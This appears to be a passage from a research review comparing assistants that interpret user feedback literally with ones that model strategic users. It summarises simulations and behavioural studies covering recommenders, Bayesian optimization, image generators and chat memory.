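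In a separate simulation, planned answers also helped a program that learns to sort wines by quality. The program asks for the label of whichever wine it is least sure about. The simulated teacher knows the right labels for a pool of 2,000 wines, and gives a false one when that would make the program more accurate overall. After about 20 labels, the program was nearly as accurate as one trained on the whole pool. The simulation didn't test a version of the program that models the teacher's strategy, so it shows only what a user can gain by planning.

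The example with ten items shows how the opposite mismatch causes a loss. A literal user says no to item 6 because it is a poor item. The strategy-aware assistant assumes she said no because she prefers what would follow, so it moves away from the higher peak, where her best items are. Further honest answers give the assistant more evidence for a goal she doesn't have.

The paper shows this loss and the gain with strategic users in graphs and describes both as marked. It gives no figures for calculating a break-even share, so the simulation confirms that both mistakes do harm but doesn't show which does more.

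### Longer plans and careless users

A user might plan further ahead than the next item, but exact planning quickly becomes too slow because any of the 100 items could follow each answer. Planning four steps ahead would mean considering 100⁴, or 100 million, possible sequences of items for each first answer. Peltola and colleagues therefore replaced the possible next items with a single imaginary item that has their average features. The sequences then differ only in the user's later answers, which leaves 2³ = 8 of them.

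Matched pairs that planned two to four steps ahead did better than those that planned one, with the clearest improvement at three and four steps. The assistant always expected as many steps as the user planned, so this result doesn't show what happens if the assistant expects four steps and the user thinks only about the next item. That mismatch may be more realistic, since Peltola and colleagues don't expect people to predict an interactive system far in advance.

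They also tried less careful users, with a β of 5 or 10 instead of 20, and performance fell markedly at low values. This is probably because the assistant learns far less from a planned answer at β = 5, as the two-item table shows. Raising the number of words from 100 to 500 made little difference to the pattern.

### An assistant that considers both readings

The mixture assistant doesn't have to choose between the two user models. It assumes that each answer is strategic with probability α and literal otherwise:

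P(answer | θ, α) = (1 − α) × P_literal(answer | θ) + α × P_strategic(answer | θ)

The assistant starts by treating every value of α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then learns α together with the user's goal. If the user's first five answers were all unmistakably strategic, the assistant's average estimate of α would rise from 1/2 to 6/7, and after 30 such answers it would be 31/32. Most single answers are ambiguous, so in practice the assistant learns more slowly.

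The mixture also protects the assistant from a wrong user model before it has learned much about α, much as a finite β protects it from a user's slips. Suppose that, under the user's true goal, a yes to item 6 would raise the expected score of the next item by 0.6. With β = 20, the strategic model gives a no a probability of 1/(1 + exp(12)), or about 6 in a million. If the user is literal and says no, the strategy-aware assistant all but rules out her true goal. The literal model gives the same no a probability of 94%, so a mixture with α = 1/2 gives it 47%, and her true goal remains plausible.

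In the simulation, the mixture assistant performed about as well as the strategy-aware one with strategic users and about as well as the literal one with literal users, so it avoided most of the loss from a mismatch and gave up little of the gain. This assistant can learn about one person from 30 answers, whereas the mixture robot in the block task needed to know the share of strategic users. If this result carried over to real users, a designer with enough interactions per person would no longer need to know the break-even share.

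It is uncertain how well the mixture model would work for other kinds of users, because every simulated user was one of the two types it contains. Peltola and colleagues did not test it on users who misunderstand how the assistant learns or who exaggerate their interest in everything. Neither part of the mixture describes such users, and learning α can't correct for that.

### The same formula on both sides

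The simulation favours modelling in another way too. It generated the strategic user's answers with the same formula, planning horizon and β of 20 that the strategy-aware assistant used to interpret them. The user knew her goal exactly and could calculate how a literal assistant would respond to each answer. The simulation therefore compares an assistant that has a perfectly accurate model of the user with a literal assistant that has a wrong one. The result is better read as what modelling can gain when the model fits than as a forecast for real users, whose planning nobody can specify this precisely.

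Some of the difference between the two users may also come from noise. The literal user answers by chance, so she may accept a word once and reject it the next time. The strategic user is often more consistent at β = 20. A person who answered honestly and consistently could give a literal assistant better information than the simulated literal user did.

The conference reviewers of Peltola and colleagues wanted more theory. One wanted the paper to explain why false answers help and under what conditions. Another asked for a joint solution for both players, because without one the reviewer couldn't see why the combination works. A third found no theoretical guarantees for the bandit algorithm in this setting. Besides its simulations, the paper includes a word-search study of ten people.

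### Users who misjudge the assistant

The three later simulations of assistants below vary the user in other ways but don't compare strategic with literal modelling. *Artificial Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop* (Katt and Kaski, 2025) is the closest to the work of Peltola and colleagues. Its user has a belief about how the system learns and an objective that depends on what the system will conclude. She picks, with some noise, the feedback that best serves her objective given that belief.

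The simulations tested the strategic user in *Bayesian optimization*, where a system looks for the highest point of an unknown function by asking for its value at one place after another. For example, a baker might help such a system find the best oven temperature. If the best temperature is 220 degrees and the system asks about 210, an ordinary user would report how good the bread was at 210. The strategic user would overstate it, so that the system's best guess moves closer to 220.

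The user's feedback led the system to better solutions than truthful feedback did when she was right about its starting beliefs, but made it perform worse when she was wrong about them. For example, the baker might expect the system to search just above 210 after a high rating, when it actually stays where it is. The middle inequality of the ranking can therefore fail because of the user's mistaken beliefs as well as noisy choices.

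A second test used a recommender that learns from the items a user chooses to label. It did well when the user labelled items at random, but poorly when she labelled only the best and worst of those it showed her. Katt and Kaski consider this second way of labelling reasonable for a person, and someone might well adopt it to be helpful. An assistant that took it into account might regain some of the lost performance, but they didn't test one.

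All these tests used an ordinary literal system. Katt and Kaski propose using their user model to interpret feedback, which would make the system strategy-aware, but they present the idea as preliminary. According to a fuller account of the same kind of model in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the inference relies on knowing both the user's objective and what she believes about the system. The second requirement is demanding, given how much harm a user's mistaken belief did in the first test.

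### Users who may ignore advice

An assistant can also adapt to its user without treating her as strategic. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user follows each one with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. (This α is the chance that she accepts advice, not the weight in the mixture model.)

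They show with a small example why the best plan for the task can be bad advice. At a fork, going left earns 0.5 points. Going right leads to a second fork, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the first fork and would choose at random at the second, so on her own she earns 0.5. The best plan is to go right twice. If the assistant suggests that, her average is

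(1 − α) / 2 + α²

This is more than 0.5 only if α is above 1/2. At α = 1/4 it is about 0.44, so the advice leaves her worse off than no advice. The advice gets her to the second fork but doesn't make her likely to take the right turn there.

Their assistant therefore estimates α and the user's own habits from how she responds. The probability it gives to her action a after suggesting action b is

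α × (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (probability of a under her own habits)

This is also a mixture model, with the same structure as the one for yes/no answers, but it mixes accepting advice with following a habit. Both are ways of doing the task, and neither depends on what the assistant will learn. In the terms used here, the assistant models an imperfect literal user.

In the simulations, a user had to reach a target on a grid where some landmarks attracted or repelled her. Across 20 sets of these preferences, advice that took her behaviour into account earned more reward on average than advice that assumed she would comply, especially when she rarely accepted it. With strongly repellent areas and acceptance rates of up to 30%, an assistant that learned about her as it went along did about as well as one that started with a model of her. When the user moved at random, the learning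 assistant did about as well as advice that assumed compliance.

Here too, some mistakes did more harm than others, and performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. In another test, the user became less willing to listen with each suggestion, and the assistant, which could also stay silent, saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. This user reacts to the assistant's past behaviour but doesn't try to influence what it does next. The assistant also knows the task's rewards from the start, so it has no hidden goal to infer from her actions.

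### A user model learned from players

The largest of these simulations is AssistanceZero, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work on assistance games. The assistant learns by playing many games with a simulated user, so the way it interprets people's actions comes from that user.

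For simplicity, Laidlaw and colleagues define the user as someone whose next action depends only on the current state of the world and her goal. The state includes the blocks the assistant has placed, so she can respond to them, for example by removing a wrong one. It doesn't include what the assistant believes, so the definition excludes a user who places a block to correct the assistant's misunderstanding.

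They then compared eight models of such a user. Two of them learned by reinforcement learning to build houses alone, and one of these approximates noisily rational choice. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built half of the houses alone and half with an experienced player as their assistant. The last three combined each imitation model with planning, so that they built more efficiently but still in a human way. The table shows the error of four of these models in predicting people's actions (lower is better) and how much of a house each had built after ten minutes alone:

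| User model | Error, people alone | Error, people with an assistant | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| People | – | – | 80% |

The first two models build much faster than people and predict them badly. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight, the assistants trained with those two did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that people are rational or noisily rational. This matters for strategy-aware assistants because most of them use the same assumption and add planning about the assistant. An assistant can model the user's strategy correctly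 and still misread her if the rest of its user model is wrong.

The main tests used the model in the fourth row. On its own, this simulated user needed 245 building actions and finished 90% of a house. With an assistant trained by playing an assistance game, it needed 179 and finished 93%, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Two other assistants, trained by imitation, saved it only four or five actions. These tests compare ways of training an assistant, with the same simulated user throughout.

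Some strategic behaviour may have entered the user model through the recordings. If the five players made an effort to show their human helper what they wanted, a model that imitates them would do the same, and the assistant would learn what such actions mean without being programmed to. The recordings offer only weak evidence of this. In games with a helper, the imitation model trained only on solo games had an error of 2.15, and the one trained only on games with a helper had an error of 2.06. Players therefore seem to have acted a little differently when they had help, but they may have been either teaching the helper or leaving part of the work to them.

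The trained assistant picks up on small cues. In one game it built the walls a block too high, the player removed one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as learning from a correction. Either a strategy-aware assistant responding to a deliberate signal or a literal assistant could behave this way, since a player who just wants a lower wall would also start by removing one block. To tell the two apart, they would have needed to train a second assistant with a user who plans around what the assistant infers, and none of the eight user models was designed to do that.

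## Behavioural studies: do people steer systems that learn from them?

The strategic users in the simulations plan their answers because researchers programmed them to. A designer needs to know what share of real people plan their answers, to compare it with the break-even share.

A user is strategic in this sense only if she is *steering* what the system learns, for example by "liking" a dull song so that a music service will play more of that genre tomorrow. Someone who rewords a search that found nothing is only *adapting* to the system to get a better result now.

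### Separating strategy from taste

Records of clicks can't show whether a person is steering, because nobody knows what she would have clicked on otherwise. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* gets around this with a definition and an experiment. Let U(Z, B) be a user's payoff from responding to item Z with behaviour B. A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest U(Z, B) for each item. A strategic user chooses her behaviour to maximize her expected total over T recommendations,

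E[ U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) ]

given what she believes about how her responses affect later items. If T is 1, the two users behave identically.

Taste affects how both naive and strategic users behave, but only strategic users are also affected by their beliefs about the algorithm and by the number of recommendations still to come. If researchers change only those beliefs or only that number, a naive user should behave as before. Random assignment makes tastes similar across groups, so the researchers don't need to know what anyone likes.

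They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and excluded 93 for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a stock of chart music, whatever the listener did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in recommendations.

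The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new artists at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing about the algorithm.

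Participants who read that likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time mattered. The first group gave 2.9 more than people who received no information, and the second gave 3.0 fewer. Expecting personal recommendations also made people more active. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls.

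Participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers argue that this can't explain all the results. People who read the message about listening time gave fewer likes, even though it didn't mention them. Each person also saw only one description of the study's purpose, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing.

### What the extra likes show

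One result fits the definition poorly. Information about how the algorithm learned changed people's use of likes and dislikes about as much when they expected no recommendations as when they expected some, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. People who expected no recommendations had little to gain from influencing the algorithm, so the information should have mattered less to them. They may have been following habits from real music services, as the researchers suggest, or they may just have wanted to give the study useful data.

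The results for listening time are weaker. A strategic listener who thinks time matters should stay longer on songs she wants more of and leave the others sooner, which would make her listening times more varied. Listening times varied slightly more among people who read that time mattered, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They varied less among people who expected recommendations, because those people moved through the songs quickly.

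The experiment also counts likes and dislikes without establishing whether they were sincere. Someone who expects recommendations may rate more songs and rate every one honestly. A literal assistant would interpret those ratings correctly, but would be wrong to treat a missing "like" as indifference, since people use the button less when they think it has no effect. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that feedback depends on what people believe about the system, and much weaker evidence that they give false feedback.

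The researchers say that their experiment can't show how many people strategized, because it measures average effects. However, a new calculation from their published distributions gives a minimum for the share of participants whose behaviour depended on what they were told. Of the participants who read that listening time mattered, 23% gave at most one like or dislike, compared with 4% of those who read that likes mattered. Since the groups were otherwise alike, at least 19% of participants would have given at most one after reading the first message but more than one after reading the second. Allowing for chance, that minimum is between about 13% and 25%. A similar calculation for the promise of recommendations gives at least 11%, because 52% of people without that promise gave five or fewer likes and dislikes, compared with 41% of people with it. The true shares could be much higher, and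 some of these people may have changed their behaviour for reasons other than strategy.

People also differed in how they responded to the promise of recommendations. Frequent users of music services gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes because of it, while infrequent users, who probably had less to gain from good recommendations, gave 1.5 more. Participants under 35 responded mainly by skipping songs faster, while older ones rated more songs and used the controls more. The least active people hardly responded, as about 15% gave at most one like or dislike with or without the promise.

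### What people say they do on real platforms

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other 25% gave unclear answers.

These percentages are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the share of users classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree. Because the question was whether they *ever* do this, someone who did it once could truthfully answer yes.

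One respondent gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others don't "like" songs they enjoy, so that similar artists won't fill their feed. Some use private browsing or keep several YouTube accounts. One person presses "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy, to stay unpredictable. An assistant that expects users to send helpful signals might interpret the punk fan's thumbs-up correctly, but it would misread the person who is trying to confuse it.

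Other surveys also find that many people report steering. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence what they will see later. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 people in the United States, of whom 68 reported deliberately interacting with content to change their recommendations and 62 reported deliberately avoiding content for the same reason. The sample was small, and the paper presents the results as preliminary.

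In the same survey, 32 people had tried to change what other users see. Most of those who did this by interacting with content wanted to promote a creator or source they liked or supported. One respondent liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video so that it would reach more people. She was acting strategically, but not to teach the platform her own tastes. A literal assistant would conclude that she enjoys fundraising videos, and a strategy-aware one that assumes she is teaching it her tastes might conclude this even more firmly.

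Self-reports can also miss steering. In the music experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. But those who did not report a change still gave about two more likes and dislikes when they read that these mattered. Those who reported a change gave 3.7 more, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Some people may therefore adjust their feedback without noticing.

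Steering also depends on beliefs that may be wrong. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research in which people act on "folk theories" of how recommendation algorithms work. The plan to watch a cat video but withhold the "like" would backfire on TikTok, which, according to *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, relies most heavily on watch time. The music experiment changed what people believed about the algorithm but didn't measure whether acting on those beliefs got them better recommendations.

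### Steering an optimizer

In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) measured whether steering improves results. Their program used Bayesian optimization, as in Katt and Kaski's simulations, to search for the highest point of a curve that only the participant could see. Each of the 21 participants answered the program's questions about the curve's height by moving a line up or down on a screen. The score was the greatest true height found so far, scaled from 0 to 100.

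The program was a literal assistant because it treated every answer as the true height. It then asked about the position with the highest sum of estimated height and uncertainty. In one illustration, an honest answer leads the program to estimate that the best point is near a minor peak, while an answer that is too high leads it to explore an area it has little information about.

The researchers measured steering as the gap between the participant's answer and the true height, scaled from 0 (an honest answer) to 100 (the largest gap the screen allowed). The average was 19.7, with a standard deviation of 26.1. The on-screen question asked for the actual height, and nothing on the screen told participants to give a different answer. But the measure also counts gaps caused by careless clicks or misunderstandings, so it can't show by itself that people were steering on purpose.

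The scores give better evidence. The researchers ran the same program on the same curves, with the same first question but true answers throughout. Participants scored higher than this baseline overall, and their scores rose faster as the questions went on. Only two people did worse. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see how the program would react. Moderate steering appeared to work better than very little or a great deal.

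The experiment by Colella and colleagues provides evidence from people for the middle inequality in Milli and Dragan's ranking, in which a strategic user does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user does. Colella and colleagues suggest that a program able to anticipate steering could do even better, but they didn't build one, so their experiment measures what people gain by steering, not what an assistant would gain by modelling it.

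The conditions also made steering unusually easy. Participants saw the whole curve, and after each answer they saw the program's updated estimate and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without this display, people were much less able to steer. Eighteen of the 21 participants had a background in computing, technology or engineering, and everyone had practice rounds. Those who already knew how this kind of program works improved faster, although their overall scores were not significantly higher. Someone choosing films does not see what the service has inferred about her, and she may not know her own tastes as well as the participants knew the curve.

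Participants could also see the highest point but had no direct way to tell the program where it was, because they could only answer questions about other places. A button for "look further left" might have helped as much as a false answer. It would also have kept the program's data accurate, whereas an exaggerated answer leaves a mistake in its estimate of the curve. That mistake doesn't affect the score, which counts only the best point found, but a recommender that used the same answers again later might do worse because of it.

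### Rewording a prompt

People who use image generators and chatbots often change how they phrase requests, which can look like steering. Jahani, Manning and colleagues studied this with 1,893 participants in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). Each participant saw a target picture and wrote at least ten prompts to make an image generator reproduce it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user.

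People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average than people with DALL-E 2, and their pictures were closer to the target. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the improvement. The other half came from the different prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3. These prompts gave no significant benefit when run through DALL-E 2, so people had adapted to what their own model could do.

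None of this was steering, because the researchers told participants that the generator had no memory and treated each prompt separately. A prompt could affect only the pictures it produced, so everyone in the experiment was a literal user in this report's terms. The result shows how quickly ordinary people can learn what a system responds to, which they would also need to do to steer one. It also means a company can't conclude that its users are strategic just because they change their behaviour after an update.

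GPT-4's automatic rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the advantage that DALL-E 3 had over DALL-E 2. Users wanted a faithful copy of a particular picture, but GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed the meaning. GPT-4 had no model of strategic behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test a strategy-aware assistant. It does show that an assistant designed to look beyond a user's literal words can perform much worse if it misjudges what the user intends.

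### Shaping what a chat assistant remembers

Users can steer a chat assistant once it carries information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT can store a fact at the user's request or pick one out of a conversation on its own. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user. The system made the rest automatically. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) likewise found that the system has far more influence than the user over what it stores.

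A direct command to remember something is clearly an attempt to influence later responses. But 4.64% is a share of memory updates, not of people, and the commands may have come mostly from a few users or from many users who gave one each. The automatic updates may also include steering. For example, a user might mention that she is a vegetarian while asking about trains, because she expects the assistant to remember it when she later asks for recipes. This would appear in the records as an automatic update.

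An assistant can also act correctly on a command such as "remember that I'm a vegetarian" by taking it literally, even though the user says it to influence later conversations. If people can state what they want the system to learn, they have less reason to hint at it through their other behaviour, so modelling their strategy adds less.

Some people want more of this control. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own chatbots, several participants wanted to delete certain conversations from the chatbot's memory. One suggested blocking memories and restoring them later, and another wanted to keep everything. These wishes don't show how people would use such a feature or whether they would change what they tell a chatbot.

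Evidence over longer periods is also missing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want an assistant to use what it remembers, with profiles based partly on their own ChatGPT conversations. It notes that adding, updating and deleting memories may change what users later expect from the assistant. But it collected judgements of individual responses and didn't follow how people's behaviour changed as an assistant learned about them.

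### Comparing these figures with a break-even share

None of these studies gives a share of strategic users that a designer could compare directly with a break-even share. The closest figure is the 47% from the survey of music listeners. If 47% of users in the block-building task were strategic, the better choice of robot would depend on the starting probability the robot gives the square. At 0.3, the break-even share is 14%, so the strategy-aware robot would be better. At 0.1, it is 78%, so the literal robot would be better. At 0.2, it is 50%, which is close enough to 47% that the uncertainty in ChatGPT's classification alone could change the answer.

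Even an accurate figure would be hard to use, because it counts people who steer at least occasionally, while the break-even formula assumes that a strategic user acts strategically whenever the assistant has to interpret her. Suppose 47% of people steer, but only in one action out of ten. If everyone acts equally often, fewer than 5% of actions are strategic. An assistant that can't tell which actions are strategic should then use the literal reading in all three cases.

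The formula also assumes that every strategic user behaves as the assistant expects. The surveys count the punk fan, the person with several accounts and the person who boosts other people's videos all as strategic users. A strategy-aware assistant gains only from users whose strategy it models well enough to interpret, and there are fewer of them than people who say they steer.

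## Experiments: demonstrations and yes/no answers from people

Surveys can count the people who steer a system, but to find out whether an assistant understands those people better when it allows for steering, researchers have to compare a strategy-aware assistant with a literal one on real people's behaviour. Two such studies reached opposite results. Milli and Dragan found that a literal robot learned at least as well as a strategy-aware one from people's demonstrations, even when the people were trying to teach. Peltola and colleagues found that an assistant that allowed for strategic answers beat a literal one in a word search.

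### Showing a route and just taking it

Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), for which Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move a marker across a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. The other three colours, orange, purple and cyan, could each be safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the player 2 points. This gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and an observer has to work out from the route which one applies.

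The participants first practised with all eight combinations. Then the researchers told them which colours were safe and had them cross the grid once for each combination. Half earned money only for their own points. The other half expected another person to watch their route, without seeing the points, and then cross a different grid. Participants in this second group would also earn money for that person's points. Nobody learned what an observer had concluded from a route. Two people had missing data, which left 29 in each group.

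Someone who only wants to reach the yellow tile may never touch a purple one, so an observer can't tell from her route whether purple is safe. To show the observer more, the people who were trying to teach visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked in loops. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups still earned about the same number of points from their own routes.

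Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard learning algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. It recovered the true values of the tiles more accurately from the teaching group's routes. Like the optimization experiment by Colella and colleagues, this result supports the claim that a literal assistant does better with strategic users than with literal ones. Ho and colleagues didn't compare the algorithm with a strategy-aware one, but Milli and Dragan did.

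### The literal robot comes out ahead

Both of their robots began by giving each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. The literal robot expected a noisily rational walker who cares only about points. The strategy-aware robot expected a walker who also earns a bonus at every step, equal to

κ × (the rise in a literal robot's belief in the true combination)

If later bonuses count as much as earlier ones, the bonuses over the whole route add up to κ × (final belief − 1/8). κ therefore measures how many points the walker would give up to get her message across. For example, with κ = 4, taking the literal robot from complete ignorance to certainty would be worth 3.5 points to her, so she would take one step on a dangerous tile to do it, but not two.

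Each robot guessed the combination it found most probable, and the guess counted as correct only if all three colours were right. A random guess would succeed one time in eight. The table compares the order that the theory predicts with the order in the data:

| Accuracy | Theory | People's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Strategic user, strategy-aware robot | Strategic user, literal robot |
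| Second | Strategic user, literal robot | Strategic user, strategy-aware robot |
| Third | Literal user, literal robot | Literal user, literal robot |
| Lowest | Literal user, strategy-aware robot | Literal user, strategy-aware robot |

Here "strategic user" means someone in the group with a reason to teach. Only the top two places have changed, but this removes the case for the strategy-aware robot. If it gains nothing with strategic users and loses with literal ones, it cannot break even at any share of strategic users.

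The difference between the top two pairings was not statistically significant, but the strategy-aware robot may still have been slightly better. The 29 people in the teaching group gave 232 demonstrations. If only one of the two robots was right on a fifth of these (about 46), a rough calculation shows that chance alone could make the robots differ in accuracy by up to about 6 percentage points in 95% of repetitions. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because demonstrations by the same person resemble each other.

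### Some of the teachers weren't teaching

When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated users who followed the models exactly, the strategy-aware robot beat the literal one when those users were strategic, as the theory predicts. The trouble therefore came from differences between real teachers and the model of a teacher.

They suspected that some people in the teaching group had simply done the task instead of teaching, so they checked which model described each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who had no reason to teach, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. Because that group had only about 30 people, its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

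Next they simulated a teaching group in which only 70% followed the teaching model. The strategy-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. These figures imply that the strategy-aware robot was right about nearly all of the 70% who taught and about two thirds of the 30% who were literal users, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.9.

People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single route. Milli and Dragan tested this with a mixture model that weights the teaching interpretation of each step by α. The single value of α that best fitted the whole group was 0.5. When every simulated user had that value, the strategy-aware robot was still right 97% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 90% again when each had the value that best fitted one real person. These individual values tended to cluster towards 0 and 1. That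 probably explains the drop, because someone who never teaches gives the robot none of the clues that it still gets from someone who teaches on half her steps.

A mixture of the two models predicted people's steps far better than either pure model, even with α at 0.01 or 0.99. Such a small change can help this much only if the pure models assign almost no probability to some of the steps people took.

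This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the strategy-aware robot would still have beaten the literal one, but it didn't with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the teaching model in other ways, and that the literal robot performs better despite those departures, whatever they are. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot than its tolerance of literal users.

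One such departure appeared in another experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, where people had to show which of three places on a grid they were heading for. Some of the teachers swerved on their way to one corner, perhaps to make their destination obvious. They did this in an average of 0.83 out of three rounds, compared with 0.26 for people who were just doing the task. The researchers' model had predicted no difference, so a robot that relies on such a model can't interpret a swerve as a signal.

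### The repair that failed

To improve the strategy-aware robot, Milli and Dragan gave it a model in which people mix teaching and doing. The new model predicted people's steps much more accurately, but the robot did no better. This surprising result led them to prove that a better predictor can be worse at inference.

The mixture robot is the literal robot at α = 0 and the strategy-aware robot at α = 1. Those two were about equally accurate with the teaching group, so the mixture could improve noticeably only by being more accurate than both. This is one reason not to conclude too much from its failure.

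The repair also used the wrong kind of mixture for the people it was meant to fit. It gave everyone the same α and treated each step as a fresh toss of a coin. If people are mostly one type or the other, a robot should instead ask whether the whole route came from a teacher or from someone doing the task. Take a consistently literal user whose five steps each have a probability of 0.5 under the literal model and 0.05 under the teaching model. Three mixtures with even starting odds give her route these probabilities:

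| Mixture | Probability of the route |
|---|---|
| Each person is one type throughout | 0.0156 |
| Each person has her own α, which the robot doesn't know | 0.0058 |
| Everyone has α = 0.5 at every step | 0.0016 |

Her behaviour is ten times less likely under the mixture in the last row than under the one in the first. Milli and Dragan used fixed types to simulate users but didn't build a robot that used them to interpret real users. Such a robot might also have failed, because it would still have the same inaccurate model of how teachers behave.

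### Human observers of the same routes

People can also act as the observer, without a formal model of teaching. For *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), Ho, Littman and colleagues showed all 464 routes from both groups to new participants. Each participant watched one route and judged whether each colour was safe. The researchers told some participants that the person on the grid knew about the observer and was trying to show which colours were safe, and told the others nothing about this.

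Routes from the teaching group raised observers' odds of judging a colour correctly by a factor of about 1.5. Expecting to be taught raised the odds by a factor of 1.14, which was only just statistically significant. For an observer who would otherwise judge 80% of colours correctly, the first effect raises accuracy to about 86% and the second to 82%. So people gained a little by allowing for teaching, in a task where Milli and Dragan's robot gained nothing.

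In theory, this expectation should hurt when it is false. The experiment showed no clear sign of that, since the benefit did not differ significantly between the two sets of routes. But the observers who were told nothing about teaching may have assumed it anyway, which would have made the two conditions more alike than the researchers intended.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) is a third analysis that tested computer models on the same routes. It compared a literal observer, a strategy-aware one and one that was unsure whether the person was teaching. All three learned more from the teaching group. Human judgements followed the same general pattern as the first two models, with a large benefit from routes made to teach and a small one from interpreting routes as teaching. In this analysis, the strategy-aware model did slightly better than the literal one on the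 same demonstrations where Milli and Dragan found it did slightly worse.

Differences in scoring may be responsible. Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, whereas Milli and Dragan required a single guess that was right about all three colours. A robot that is right about each colour 90% of the time, independently, gets all three right only 73% of the time. Milli and Dragan's scoring also gives no credit for assigning the right answer a high probability if a wrong answer gets a slightly higher one.

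The amount of noise each robot assumes in people's behaviour could matter too. Milli and Dragan took their settings from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, in which the literal observer expects a person with a β of 1/3 and the strategy-aware observer expects a β of 1. Ignoring any bonus for teaching, a person with a β of 1/3 avoids a needless loss of 2 points 66% of the time, compared with 88% for a β of 1. If the two robots inherited these settings, the literal one also allowed for more mistakes. Some of its robustness would then come from that allowance, which could be built into a strategy-aware robot as well.

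### Twenty words and fifteen questions

Peltola and colleagues recruited ten university students and researchers for a live version of their simulated word search. Each round began with a target word, and the participants answered the system's questions by typing "y" or "n". Their task was to help the system find the target as fast as possible, and they could win an extra cinema ticket for speed.

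Each of 20 words served once as the target with each of two systems, a literal one and one that used the mixture model from the simulations. A round lasted 15 questions, so each person gave 300 answers to each system, and the session took 75 minutes on average. The systems looked identical, opened with the same question for a given person and target, and came in random order. Participants didn't know which one they were using.

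The score was again the total relevance of the words the system asked about. People scored noticeably higher with the mixture system, and after 12 questions the difference was significant at p < 0.01. To reach that level with only ten participants, the average advantage must have been large, slightly more than one standard deviation of the advantage across participants.

An earlier version of the paper was more careful about the cause of this seemingly clear win for modelling strategy. In *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) wrote that they had not controlled for all the human factors involved. They could not convincingly conclude that the improvement came from users having a useful idea of how the system worked and the system capturing that idea. The main text of the published version omits this caution and calls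 the results encouraging.

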